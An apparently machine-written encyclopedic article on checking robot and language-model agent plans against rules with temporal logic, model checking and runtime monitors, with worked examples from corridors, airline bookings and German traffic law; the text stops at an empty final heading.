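# Checking AI plans against rules in robotics and other safety-critical settings

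## Plans, rules and the check between them

Checking an AI plan against rules means comparing what a machine is about to do with what the law, a technical standard or its operator requires, before or while it moves. The practice matters wherever software chooses the actions of a machine that can injure people or destroy itself, such as a car, ship, radiotherapy machine or Mars rover. It draws on two older fields, automated planning, a branch of AI that develops methods for finding actions that lead to a goal, and formal verification, a branch of computer science that develops methods for establishing by calculation that a design has a stated property.

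A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a program that selects actions, meant to reach a goal. A *planner* is the system that produces the plan, and a *language-model planner* is one built on a large language model. A *rule* is a requirement on behaviour that comes from outside the planner, from law, a standard, an operator or a user. Most rules exist only as sentences. A *specification* is a rule in a form that a program can evaluate, and a *checker* is a program that determines whether a plan complies with a specification. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of this work for language models, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) write the condition being checked as π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ) satisfies the property φ.

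*Compliance* means that the plan, or the behaviour it produces, satisfies the rules. It is distinct from both success and safety. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock breaks no traffic rule but delivers nothing. If it crosses an empty road on red and arrives on time, it has broken a rule but reached its goal without harming anyone. It may also follow every rule and deliver the parcel, but create a hazard by leaving it against a fire door if no rule prohibits that.

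The literature does not always keep these apart. In automated planning, a plan is "valid" if its actions lead from the starting state to the goal. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe actions. The word "safe" is used even more loosely. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) calls a plan safe when a language model's judgment of whether it complies with a rule matches the result of a formal check. A plan that breaks the rule therefore counts as safe if the language model correctly judges that it does.

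Dantas and colleagues use a measure that combines two of the three, the "safe success rate". It is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and with a plan that satisfies φ. The two parts can differ widely. One study in their survey tested agents that carry out transactions with software tools. Blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey rates most findings in this field as very uncertain.

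### States, runs and temporal logic

The kind of checker described here works on a *transition system*, which has four parts: a finite set S of states, a subset S₀ of possible starting states, a relation R that specifies which states can follow each state, and a labelling L that gives the basic facts true in each state. A *run* is a path that starts in S₀ and follows R at each step. The sequence of labels along a run is its *trace*, and a rule about behaviour specifies which traces are allowed.

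Ordinary logic can express that a robot is moving and that a person is near, but not that one thing comes after another. *Temporal logic* adds operators for this. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, has four basic ones. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements, and ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Read as | True at a given moment when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later moment | G ¬collision |
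| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later moment | F delivered |
| X φ | next | φ is true at the moment after this one | X stop |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that | stop U green |

In the fourth example, "Stay stopped until the light is green", U also requires the light to turn green at some point. The English wording doesn't make this obvious, and no robot can guarantee it. A weaker version of the operator drops that requirement, so whoever writes the specification has to choose between the two versions.

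Formulas fall into two broad kinds, *safety properties* and *liveness properties*. A safety property rules out something bad. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) gives the example that a collision never occurs, which holds if no path through the system contains a state labelled "collision". Any run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can show that it is false, since the good thing might still happen. "Safety property" is a technical term that also covers rules unrelated to danger, such as "the shelf is never dusty".

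### The search for a counterexample

Early formal verification required people to write proofs by hand, and a short program might need a long proof. In the early 1980s, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis proposed model checking, which replaces the proof with an exhaustive search of a finite model for a run that breaks the specification. They describe the method in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*.

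To search for violations, the checker negates the formula and turns the result into a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the rule. It then moves the automaton and the model forward together through every combination of states they can reach. If the automaton accepts a run of the model, the checker prints that run as a *counterexample*. If no such run exists, the rule holds on every run. *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) notes that testing can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, because the fatal behaviour may be one that nobody tried.

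A small case shows the whole procedure. A wheeled robot has to cross a corridor in which people walk, under the rule that whenever a person is in view, the next action is stop. As a formula:

G(person → X stop)

The arrow means "if … then", and the formula is satisfied at any moment when no person is in view. Suppose the planner has produced this program:

1. Look at the corridor.
2. If a person is in view, stop for five seconds.
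3. Drive across.
4. Stop, and stay stopped.

The model must describe the surroundings as well as the program. The rule depends on only one outside fact, whether a person is in view at the end of each action. The model makes no assumption about how people behave, so either reading (person or no person) can follow either. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) build their environment models this way in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, with one state for each combination of observable facts and a transition between every two states. They then form the *product* of program and environment, in which each state pairs a point in the program with a condition of the world. Here, four steps and two readings give eight states.

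| State | Step and action | Person in view | Next action, first program | Next action, repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, look | no | drive | drive |
| 2 | 1, look | yes | stop | stop |
| 3 | 2, stop | no | drive | drive |
| 4 | 2, stop | yes | drive | stop |
| 5 | 3, drive | no | stop | stop |
| 6 | 3, drive | yes | stop | stop |
| 7 | 4, stop | no | stop | stop |
| 8 | 4, stop | yes | stop | stop |

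A run can begin in state 1 or state 2. The rule applies only in states 2, 4, 6 and 8, where a person is in view. The first program follows it in states 2, 6 and 8 but breaks it in state 4 by driving. State 4 is reachable, and the checker returns the run 2, 4, 5. In this run, the robot looks when a person is in view, stops for five seconds, and then drives without looking again, although somebody is still in view or somebody new has arrived.

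Yang, Ward and colleagues ran into this error in practice. They asked GPT-4o-mini for programs that would make an outdoor robot turn right at an intersection. The rule was that after a pedestrian came into view, the robot's next action must not be to send a velocity to the wheels. The first program failed the check, and in the counterexample another pedestrian arrived after the robot had stopped. A second program passed, and the robot carried it out safely.

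Changing "if" to "while" in line 2 repairs the corridor program, because the robot then keeps stopping as long as a person is in view. The change affects the robot's behavior only in state 4. A second search shows that the next action is stop in all four states with a person in view, so the plan complies.

The repaired program, however, no longer guarantees a crossing. Let "crossed" be true in states 7 and 8. The first program satisfies F crossed on every run, since nothing can delay it for more than one stop. The repaired program violates F crossed if somebody is always in view, because it goes from state 2 to state 4 and stays there. A counterexample to an "eventually" formula typically has this form, a path that ends in a loop. Whether this one matters depends on the corridor. A designer who is confident that the view will keep clearing can state that as an assumption and check (G F ¬person)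 → F crossed, which the repaired program satisfies.

The formula needs as much care as the program. Without the outer brackets it becomes G person → X stop, which by the usual convention means "if a person is in view at every moment, then the second action is stop". The faulty first program passes that check. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues omit the brackets from their pedestrian rule in an appendix, presumably a typo, since the group's 2024 paper includes them.

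Even the correct formula leaves out how long an action takes. It refers to the next action, and driving across is one action. If the drive lasts ten seconds and somebody steps out in the third, the model either never includes that person or triggers a stop only once the robot is on the far side, so a plan that complies with the rule may still hit someone. A designer can split the drive into short pieces and have the robot check for people after each one, or use timed and graded versions of the logic, which road rules need. Timed versions can express limits such as "within half a second", and graded versions can measure by how wide a margin a rule holds.

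A chain of plans can break a safety rule even if each plan satisfies it. Yang, Ward and colleagues prove that a chain satisfies a safety property if each plan does and the step from one plan to the next does not itself create a violation. Using this theorem would save checking the whole chain. Two copies of the repaired program, run one after the other, fail the condition on the step between plans. The first copy can end in state 8 with a person in view, and the second copy then begins by looking, when the rule requires it to stop.

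A person or program also has to translate the plan into a model. For programs, Yang, Ward and colleagues use fixed rules that convert constructions such as "if" and "while" to states and transitions, but cannot handle constructions for which they have no rule. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate plans written in plain English. It turned each fact into a true-or-false variable and each action into a change of those variables, and wrote the goal as F(goal) for the model checker NuSMV to test. With GPT-5, the resulting verdicts on a simplified benchmark were right in 95.9 per cent of cases, excluding the 6.9 per cent in which the procedure gave no verdict. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 whether the plan was valid, it was right in 99.6 per cent of cases. Some of the formal models also passed the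 check without fully reflecting what the plan meant. Even an exhaustive search is of little use if the model is wrong, so any advantage of formal checking over a language model's opinion depends on the translation.

The size of the model is the other practical limit. The time a check takes grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions. It also grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but formulas are usually short. The corridor has two conditions with one observable fact, and would have more than a million with twenty, before counting the steps of the program. Emerson and colleagues call this growth the state explosion problem and regard it as the major difficulty of the field. By the time of the lecture, compact encodings that represent large sets of states as single formulas had made it possible to check some systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states.

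Another remedy, *bounded model checking*, looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. It finds errors quickly. In one circuit with 9,510 memory elements, it found a fault 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. If it finds no counterexample, a longer one may still exist. The violation in the corridor takes two transitions, so a search limited to one would have missed it.

### What a verdict of "compliant" depends on

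The check on the repaired program was complete and its verdict was right, but it covered a table of eight rows, not an actual corridor. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, made this the central objection to the idea of proving software correct. A program works on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out, but a machine acts in the world itself. Formal methods relate the program to the model, and Smith held that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. A proof that the software matched its model would not have prevented the false alarm.

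Advocates of model checking accept much of this. In the Turing lecture, Sifakis calls for models that represent a system faithfully and requirements that omit nothing important, but adds that there is no consensus on what it means for requirements to be complete. The blogger egdaylight quotes a column on deadly software in which Nancy Leveson attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

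These objections concern different gaps. Five conditions must hold for a verdict of "compliant" to show that a machine will act safely and within its rules.

1. The specification says what the written rule requires. The checker evaluates the formula, and where formula and sentence differ, the verdict is about the formula.
2. The facts given to the checker are true. "Person" in the formula stands for whatever the camera software reports, and the rule is about people.
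3. The machine does what the checked plan says. Everything between the plan and the wheels, including timing, has to carry out the version that passed.
4. The rules cover the hazards of the setting. Keeping a rule gives no protection against a danger that the rule does not address.
5. The checker's verdict is correct. An exhaustive search must really have been exhaustive, and a checker that estimates instead of searching brings its own rate of error.

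Together, these conditions let us draw conclusions about the machine's actual behaviour from the verdict. If the verdict is correct, the plan satisfies the specification in the model. If the facts are also true and the machine follows the plan, its actual behaviour satisfies the specification too. If the specification also matches the rule, that behaviour is within the rule. The fourth condition is needed to conclude that the machine acts safely as well as within its rules. A machine may still stay out of trouble when one of the conditions fails, as a robot with a broken camera will if it meets nobody, but the verdict is not the reason.

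## Which settings need plans checked against rules

Checking plans takes effort. People have to write the formulas and model the machine and its surroundings, and Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call these two jobs the biggest bottlenecks in model checking. Many machines run safely without it. The case for checking every plan separately rests on five tests:

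- A mistake can injure people or do damage that nobody can undo.
- Rules from outside the planner already govern the activity.
- Other people rely on the machine to keep those rules.
- The plan is new each time, so approving the machine once does not cover it.
- Nobody watches closely enough to step in.

### Why these tests matter

How much harm a mistake could do determines when the check has to happen. If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the machine can act first and somebody can correct it later. *No Free Checker* (Wan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 works on judging robot behaviour, notes that one wrong action can be enough to damage the hardware, so the behaviour often has to be judged before the task ends. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failure may also leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. The harm can also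 be financial. Fisher and colleagues count automated trading programs as safety-critical because they can disrupt whole markets, as in the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock exchange.

Without outside rules, there is nothing to compare the plan with. As a shortcut for finding activities that have such rules, Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for jobs that require a licence, such as flying a plane or practising medicine. The licensing exam then gives a first list of requirements for the machine, but the list is incomplete because examiners assume that candidates have common sense and want to stay alive.

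Breaking a rule matters even when it causes no immediate harm, because other people rely on the rule being followed. Drivers cross a junction on green without slowing down because they expect the cross traffic to stop. A car that ran red lights only when its sensors showed an empty road might hurt nobody for years, but once people knew about it, they could no longer trust a green light.

When a planner writes a new program for each request, checking one program gives no assurance about the next. A check on a fixed program holds for every later run in the same conditions. Driverless trains come close to this second case. Fisher and colleagues rate their potential harm as very high, but the trains run on tracks, usually behind barriers and often to a fixed timetable, so approving such a system once covers nearly everything it will ever do. When they wrote, a driverless underground system in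 Nuremberg had run for more than a decade without an accident.

Regulators already accept a human watcher as a substitute for full rule-checking. The driver-assistance rules published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, state that a system that starts its own manoeuvres might not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and they treat the driver's continued involvement as compensation. A driverless vehicle lacks that safeguard. A watcher also needs enough time to act, and someone who takes a second to react cannot stop a robot arm that does damage in a tenth of a second.

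Each plan needs checking if the setting has rules, the plans are new and mistakes can do serious harm. If there are no rules, or if the plan is always the same, checking each plan gives no new information. If a mistake does little harm, the information isn't worth the effort. The remaining two tests affect how strict the check must be and who does it. Reliance makes each violation more harmful, while a person who watches closely can do some or all of the checking.

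### From roads to radiotherapy

Most of the settings below meet the criteria for rules, novelty and harm. They differ most in how much time is available, which ranges from milliseconds to days and largely determines whether a person can do the checking.

| Setting | Who writes the rules | Time to check | Fallback state | Who approves the plan or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Legislatures (traffic law); the UN, EU and national authorities (vehicle rules) | Seconds for a manoeuvre, milliseconds for braking | Stopped and stable | An authority or the manufacturer approves the system; nobody approves single plans |
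| Drones and aircraft | Aviation authorities | Hours or days before a flight, seconds during it | Drone: flies home, hovers or lands. Airliner: pilots take over | An authority approves the aircraft or type of operation; some flights need individual clearance |
| Ships | International Maritime Organization and national authorities | Usually minutes for an encounter | Slowed, stopped or holding position | The country of registration approves the ship, often through a private inspection body |
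| Spacecraft | The agency or company flying the mission | Hours for a Mars rover's daily plan, seconds for a grasp or docking | Safe mode: activity stops, power and radio contact continue | The operations team approves each plan |
| Industrial robots | Legislatures and standards bodies | Days for a new program, milliseconds when a person comes close | Protective stop | The manufacturer and installer assess the installation |
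| Household robots | Legislatures and standards bodies (product safety); the household | Seconds | Stopped, without dropping what it holds | The manufacturer vouches for the product; usually nobody approves plans |
| Surgery | Medical-device regulators and hospitals | Days beforehand, fractions of a second during the operation | Instruments still, surgeon in control | A regulator approves the device, the surgeon the plan |
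| Radiotherapy | Regulators, clinics and the prescribing doctor | Usually hours or days, minutes if staff adapt the plan during a visit | Beam off | A doctor and a physicist approve each plan |

A driverless car meets all five tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) separates "operational" functions such as steering and emergency braking, which take milliseconds, from "tactical" ones such as overtaking, which take seconds. No person can review plans that fast. The regulation lets an on-board or remote operator request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but forbids the operator to drive, so the car has to check its own plans.

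A drone flying beyond its pilot's sight is in a similar position, except that its operator can check the route before take-off. In an airliner, by contrast, the pilots still watch the autopilot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report with eleven case studies, describes a drone that inspects underground mines. The drone has no satellite positioning and may lose its signal, and a collision could cause a fire or an explosion. The project therefore focused on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land by itself. Hardly anybody relies on the drone to follow traffic rules in a mine without other traffic, but the possible harm is enough to justify checking its route.

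Vehicles at sea rely most heavily on each other to follow the rules. When two ships are on crossing courses, the collision rules generally require one to keep its course and speed while the other moves out of the way. Keeping course is safe only if the other ship moves. Most ships still have a crew on watch who can reject a bad plan. An underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline has no crew to do this, and Farrell and colleagues list limited communication among its main difficulties.

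Spacecraft rarely endanger people on the ground, but usually nobody can repair them. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could stop a rover heading for a ledge in time. The rover's rules come from the mission itself, and few people outside it rely on the rover to follow them, but its operators have good reason to check every plan and hours in which to do it. A spacecraft that grabs a piece of debris has only seconds for checks, so it must monitor its own actions. For one such system in Farrell and colleagues' report, engineers wrote 20 requirements on matters such as where the gripper touches the target and how hard it presses. They checked some before operation and others with runtime monitors.

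Factory robots that share space with people meet the harm, rules and reliance tests. A worker beside a robot arm relies on it to slow down or stop. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a runtime monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against limits based on standards for people and robots working together. Whether each plan needs its own check depends mostly on whether the robot repeats one program or receives a new one for each job.

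Users of home robots can sometimes create new plans themselves. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire whose users can build new behaviours from existing actions, and a tool helps verify what they enter. Fisher and colleagues rate the potential harm of home assistants as medium but the amount of regulation as low. A plan checker in a private home therefore depends heavily on rules that the manufacturer or the household supplies.

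Surgery and radiotherapy can both do permanent harm, but radiotherapy depends more on checking the plan beforehand. Fisher and colleagues left remote surgical robots out of their case studies because these have too little autonomy. A surgeon directs the instruments and can stop them if something goes wrong. In radiotherapy, staff watch the patient from outside the treatment room and can switch off the beam, but they cannot tell by watching that a dose is wrong, and a dose cannot be undone. The clinic therefore has to find errors before treatment starts, and it has to do so for every patient because each one gets a new plan. But plan checks cannot find every error. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients doses hundreds of times too high in at least six accidents. The faults were in the machine and its software, so even a perfect check of the treatment plans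 would have missed them.

### Three borderline cases

When a robot arm welds the same part all day behind a fence, engineers need to check its program once, and again after any change to the program, the tool or the layout. The arm could kill someone, safety standards apply, and nobody watches each weld. But the arm repeats the same program, and the workers outside rely on the fence and a switch that stops the arm when the gate opens, not on the plan. In daily use, that switch deserves more attention than the welding program.

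That changes if an AI system writes a new program for each part. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents now write programs for industrial controllers. Each new welding program would need a check that the arm stays inside its cell and does not hit the clamps. As long as the fence keeps people out, this check would mainly protect equipment, so the factory could accept a less strict check.

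A robot vacuum may take a different route every time, often with nobody at home, but Fisher and colleagues rate its potential harm as "none" and find only general rules that apply to it, such as those on electrical equipment and batteries. The vacuum also has its own rules, such as keeping below a maximum speed, turning away from obstacles and stopping if it detects a fault. Its designers can build these in as limits that hold whichever route it takes. Engineers often consider formal checks of real vacuums not worth the effort, and that seems right. The low rating assumes that people in the home can see the vacuum and avoid it. A robot that carries hot soup to a frail person needs a different assessment, even if it moves no faster.

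The last case is software agents that act by calling tools, for example to look up or cancel an airline booking. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name for such agents. In the paper's example, company policy allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has confirmed that no flight on the booking has already taken place. The language model writes a plan that looks up the booking, calculates its age and cancels it if it is no more than 24 hours old, without checking whether any of the flights have already taken place.

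Soteria finds the omission before the agent calls any tool. It passes the plan to Dafny, an automated program verifier, which tries to prove that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. When a plan fails, Soteria gives the language model the reason and has it try again, up to eight times in the experiments. A runtime monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it.

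The booking agent meets four of the tests, though less strongly than a car does. A cancelled seat may be gone for good, though nobody gets hurt. Company policy is an outside rule, the agent makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation, and no employee reviews the plan. Reliance is weaker because the customer counts on the policy but other travellers do not plan around it. Each plan therefore deserves a check, to protect money and fair treatment rather than safety. The check is also easier than in robotics because the facts come from a database instead of a camera, and a blocked agent can simply wait, unlike a drone in the air.

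Checking plans also helped the agent finish its work. With the language model Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative. He and colleagues attribute the gain to the plan, which gives the agent a permitted way to continue when the monitor blocks a call. The extra planning more than doubled the cost of an airline task, from about 32 to 80 US cents. The increase is small compared with the cost of a wrongly refunded ticket, but a company would have to consider how often such errors occur.

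### Plan checks and whole-system tests

A serious objection to checking individual plans is that testing the whole machine makes it unnecessary. A full test shows what the machine does with its sensors, planner and brakes working together, while a plan check covers only part of that chain. Kim and colleagues warn that a plan can pass even if it relies on outdated perception or leaves out assumptions about physical contact. In the space-debris project, trials on real hardware exposed limitations in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. A check of the plan alone would probably miss such problems.

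Road regulators mostly assess the system as a whole. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Their evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, describes the draft regulations as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

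Tests estimate how often a planner breaks a rule, whereas a plan check assesses the specific plan about to run. Suppose a planner breaks a rule in a share p of its plans. If the test plans are independent and typical of real use, the chance that all n comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5 per cent, so 300 clean tests are good evidence that the planner breaks the rule in fewer than one plan in a hundred. But a fleet making 10,000 plans a day could still break it in almost a hundred of them, and the tests don't show which ones.

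More testing lowers the rate but cannot cover every case. Fisher and colleagues note that an autonomous system can behave in a vast number of ways, and that nobody can try out millions of situations on a railway track. In *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026) also find that existing test methods are often inadequate for machines with learned components. They add that formal verification lacks suitable models for these machines.

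Test results can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which thirteen AI systems judged whether robots had succeeded at handling objects. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Even with an accurate judge, a test that checks only the outcome can miss a violation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must bring a book to a sofa without entering a certain area. The book's final position does not show whether the robot entered that area. Testers can record the whole route, but to judge it automatically they need a formula for the rule, just as a plan checker does.

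Some plans also run only once, such as one patient's treatment or a rover's first drive over new ground. Tests of the machine are still necessary, but no earlier trial can exactly reproduce these conditions, so much of the evidence about the plan has to come from checking it against the rules.

Plan checks alone did not prevent every violation when He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, unchecked plans led to 13 violations and checked plans to 10. Building plans from smaller parts that had already passed a check left 12. Only the runtime monitor brought the number to zero, because some plans never passed in full and the agent did not always follow those that had. The zero has limited meaning because the monitor blocks any call that breaks one of the formulas used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some of those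 formulas while auditing the results.

For machines that plan within seconds, the two approaches can be combined by building the checker into the machine and testing both together. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes such a checker for robots. Before the robot moves, a program steps through the plan and tracks where the robot and objects would be, which objects are hot or sharp, and how close people are. Some conditions must hold at every step, and others only before a particular action. If the plan still fails after a fixed number of repairs, the program rejects it.

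An authority can approve such a robot without seeing any of its later plans, as long as the planner and checker don't change after testing. The UN driving rules guard against such changes by banning self-modifying AI. The authority still has to confirm that the checker's formulas match the written rules, because a mistake in a formula would affect every plan the robot makes.

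## Turning a written rule into a formula: road traffic

Traffic law is useful for studying how mistakes in a formula arise because it is public and detailed, courts have interpreted it for decades, and drones have filmed thousands of drivers obeying or breaking it. Much of the research uses Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrsordnung* (StVO), and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their own traffic laws.

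Under § 4(1) of the StVO, anyone driving behind another vehicle must generally stay far enough back to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. People can follow this rule, but a program cannot evaluate it because the rule specifies no distance, braking rate or reaction time.

### From sentence to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turn a traffic rule into a formula in four steps. They collect the statutes, court decisions and legal commentary on the rule, then rewrite it more exactly in ordinary language that lawyers can check. Next, they define each term as a *predicate*, a statement that a program can evaluate as true or false from measurements. Finally, they combine the predicates into a temporal formula. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*,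 Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) call the logical part of this work "codification" and the choice of measurable meanings "concretisation", which they find harder.

For § 4(1), the more exact sentence requires a car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and takes some of that distance away, the car has a fixed time to restore it. Four predicates cover this:

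- *same_lane*: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- *in_front*: the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper.
- *cut_in*: the other vehicle is partly in the car's lane and partly in another, and is moving towards the car's lane.
- *safe_distance*: the gap between the bumpers is larger than a calculated minimum.

Linear temporal logic has no direct way to express a limit such as "within three seconds". *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds a time interval to the operators. G[0,3] φ means that φ is true at every moment of the next three seconds, and F[0,3] φ means that it is true at some moment in them. Maierhofer and colleagues also use operators that look backwards: O[0,3] φ means that φ was true at least once in the last three seconds, and P φ that it was true at the previous moment. With ∧ for "and", the rule becomes:

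G((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)

The inner bracket, cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in, is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. The whole formula therefore requires a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds.

If a van starts to cut in at second 10, the requirement does not apply until second 13. In the meantime, the car could accelerate towards the van without violating this formula. The researchers chose the three-second period, which is not in § 4(1). The words "as a rule" in the law also permit exceptions other than the one in the formula.

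### How far is far enough?

Most of the rule's meaning sits in the predicate *safe_distance*. Suppose the vehicle in front is travelling at speed v_f and brakes at a constant rate a_f. It stops after v_f²/(2a_f). The vehicle behind, at speed v_r, first covers v_r·t during the reaction time t, and then another v_r²/(2a_r) while braking. To stop without reaching the vehicle in front, it needs a starting gap larger than

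d = v_r·t + v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f)

Take speeds of 30 and 25 m/s (108 and 90 km/h), a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s² for both vehicles. The three terms are 15, 56.25 and 39.06 metres, so the minimum gap is about 32 metres. Other braking rates give other answers at the same speeds and reaction time:

| Braking of the vehicle behind | Braking of the vehicle in front | Minimum gap |
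|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 28.8 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32.2 m |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 37.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 49.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 40.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50.9 m |

A follower with slightly worse brakes than the vehicle in front needs almost as much extra room as it would if both were on a slippery road. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking at 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which gives about 24 metres. These sets of assumptions are all readings of the same legal sentence. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) note in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that the maximum braking rate to assume is not clearly defined and may change with the road surface.

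The equation itself is also limited because it compares only the points where the two vehicles stop. If the vehicle in front brakes at 4 m/s² and the one behind at 8, the equation gives a required gap of minus 7 metres, but the vehicles would collide from any starting gap below about 9 metres because the follower catches up while both are still moving. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the vehicle ahead can always brake harder. Rizaldi and colleagues built their safe-distance checker in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and proved it correct. Such a proof rules out this kind of error, but it doesn't show that the braking rates are right.

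### Scoring a trajectory

In MTL, a car that is ten centimetres too close gets the same verdict as one that is twenty metres too close. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) works directly with measured quantities, or "signals", such as speed and distance. Its predicates are inequalities, so a program can calculate by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks a rule. This number is the *robustness*, written ρ. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The program builds it up from the parts of the formula, where ∨ means "or":

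| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed < 80 | 80 − speed |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ → ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest value of ρ(φ) between a and b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest value of ρ(φ) between a and b |

"Always" takes the lowest value because one bad moment is enough to break the rule. Consider a car that approaches slower traffic at the speeds used above, so that the gap shrinks by 5 metres each second. The last two columns show the gap minus the required minimum:

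| Time | Gap | Margin if both brake at 8 m/s² | Margin if both brake at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 m | +12.8 m | +16.3 m |
| 1 s | 40 m | +7.8 m | +11.3 m |
| 2 s | 35 m | +2.8 m | +6.3 m |
| 3 s | 30 m | −2.2 m | +1.3 m |

The robustness is −2.2 metres under the first assumption and +1.3 metres under the second, so whether these three seconds of driving comply with the rule depends on a number that the law does not specify.

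Robustness scores need careful interpretation when a formula combines quantities with different units. If a car keeps its distance with 8 metres to spare and the speed limit with 1 m/s to spare, the combined robustness is 1, the smaller of the two numbers, although metres and metres per second are not comparable. Engineers have to scale the quantities first, and the choice of scale affects which rule determines the score. A high score can also mean only that the rule was far from applying, because an "if … then" formula gets a high score when its condition is clearly false.

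Graded scores help in searching for violations and in predicting them. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021) trained neural networks on real-valued versions of the predicates to predict which vehicles on a recorded highway would break a rule. A self-driving car could use such a warning because its plans normally assume that other drivers will obey the law.

### One sentence, two formulas

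Rizaldi and colleagues formalised the German rule on overtaking, § 5(4) StVO. Their program detects an overtaking manoeuvre from four moments: when the car touches the lane line, is fully in the left lane, touches the line again, and is fully back in its original lane. They proved that the program reports these lane changes correctly, and intended it for analysing the "black box" records of autonomous vehicles.

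One part of § 5(4) requires the driver to move back to the right as soon as possible. Rizaldi and colleagues write this as G(merging ↔ safe_to_return), where the double arrow means each side is true exactly when the other is. Esterle and colleagues relax the requirement because the law has several exceptions to keeping right. Their version forbids only returning before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind. A car that stays in the left lane for ten kilometres after overtaking breaks the first formula but satisfies the second.

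The two groups also define overtaking differently. For Rizaldi and colleagues, it includes changing lanes and returning. Esterle and colleagues follow court rulings under which passing another vehicle is enough. A driver who stays in the right lane and passes a slower car in the left lane has therefore overtaken on the wrong side by the second definition, but has not overtaken by the first. The rules also allow a vehicle to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts have set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues use the same figure for cars for lack of a better one.

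Esterle and colleagues wrote formulas for the main rules on roads with separate carriageways, including lane choice, overtaking, following distance and right of way, and tested the formulas on a public set of traffic recordings.

### How often drivers break the formulas

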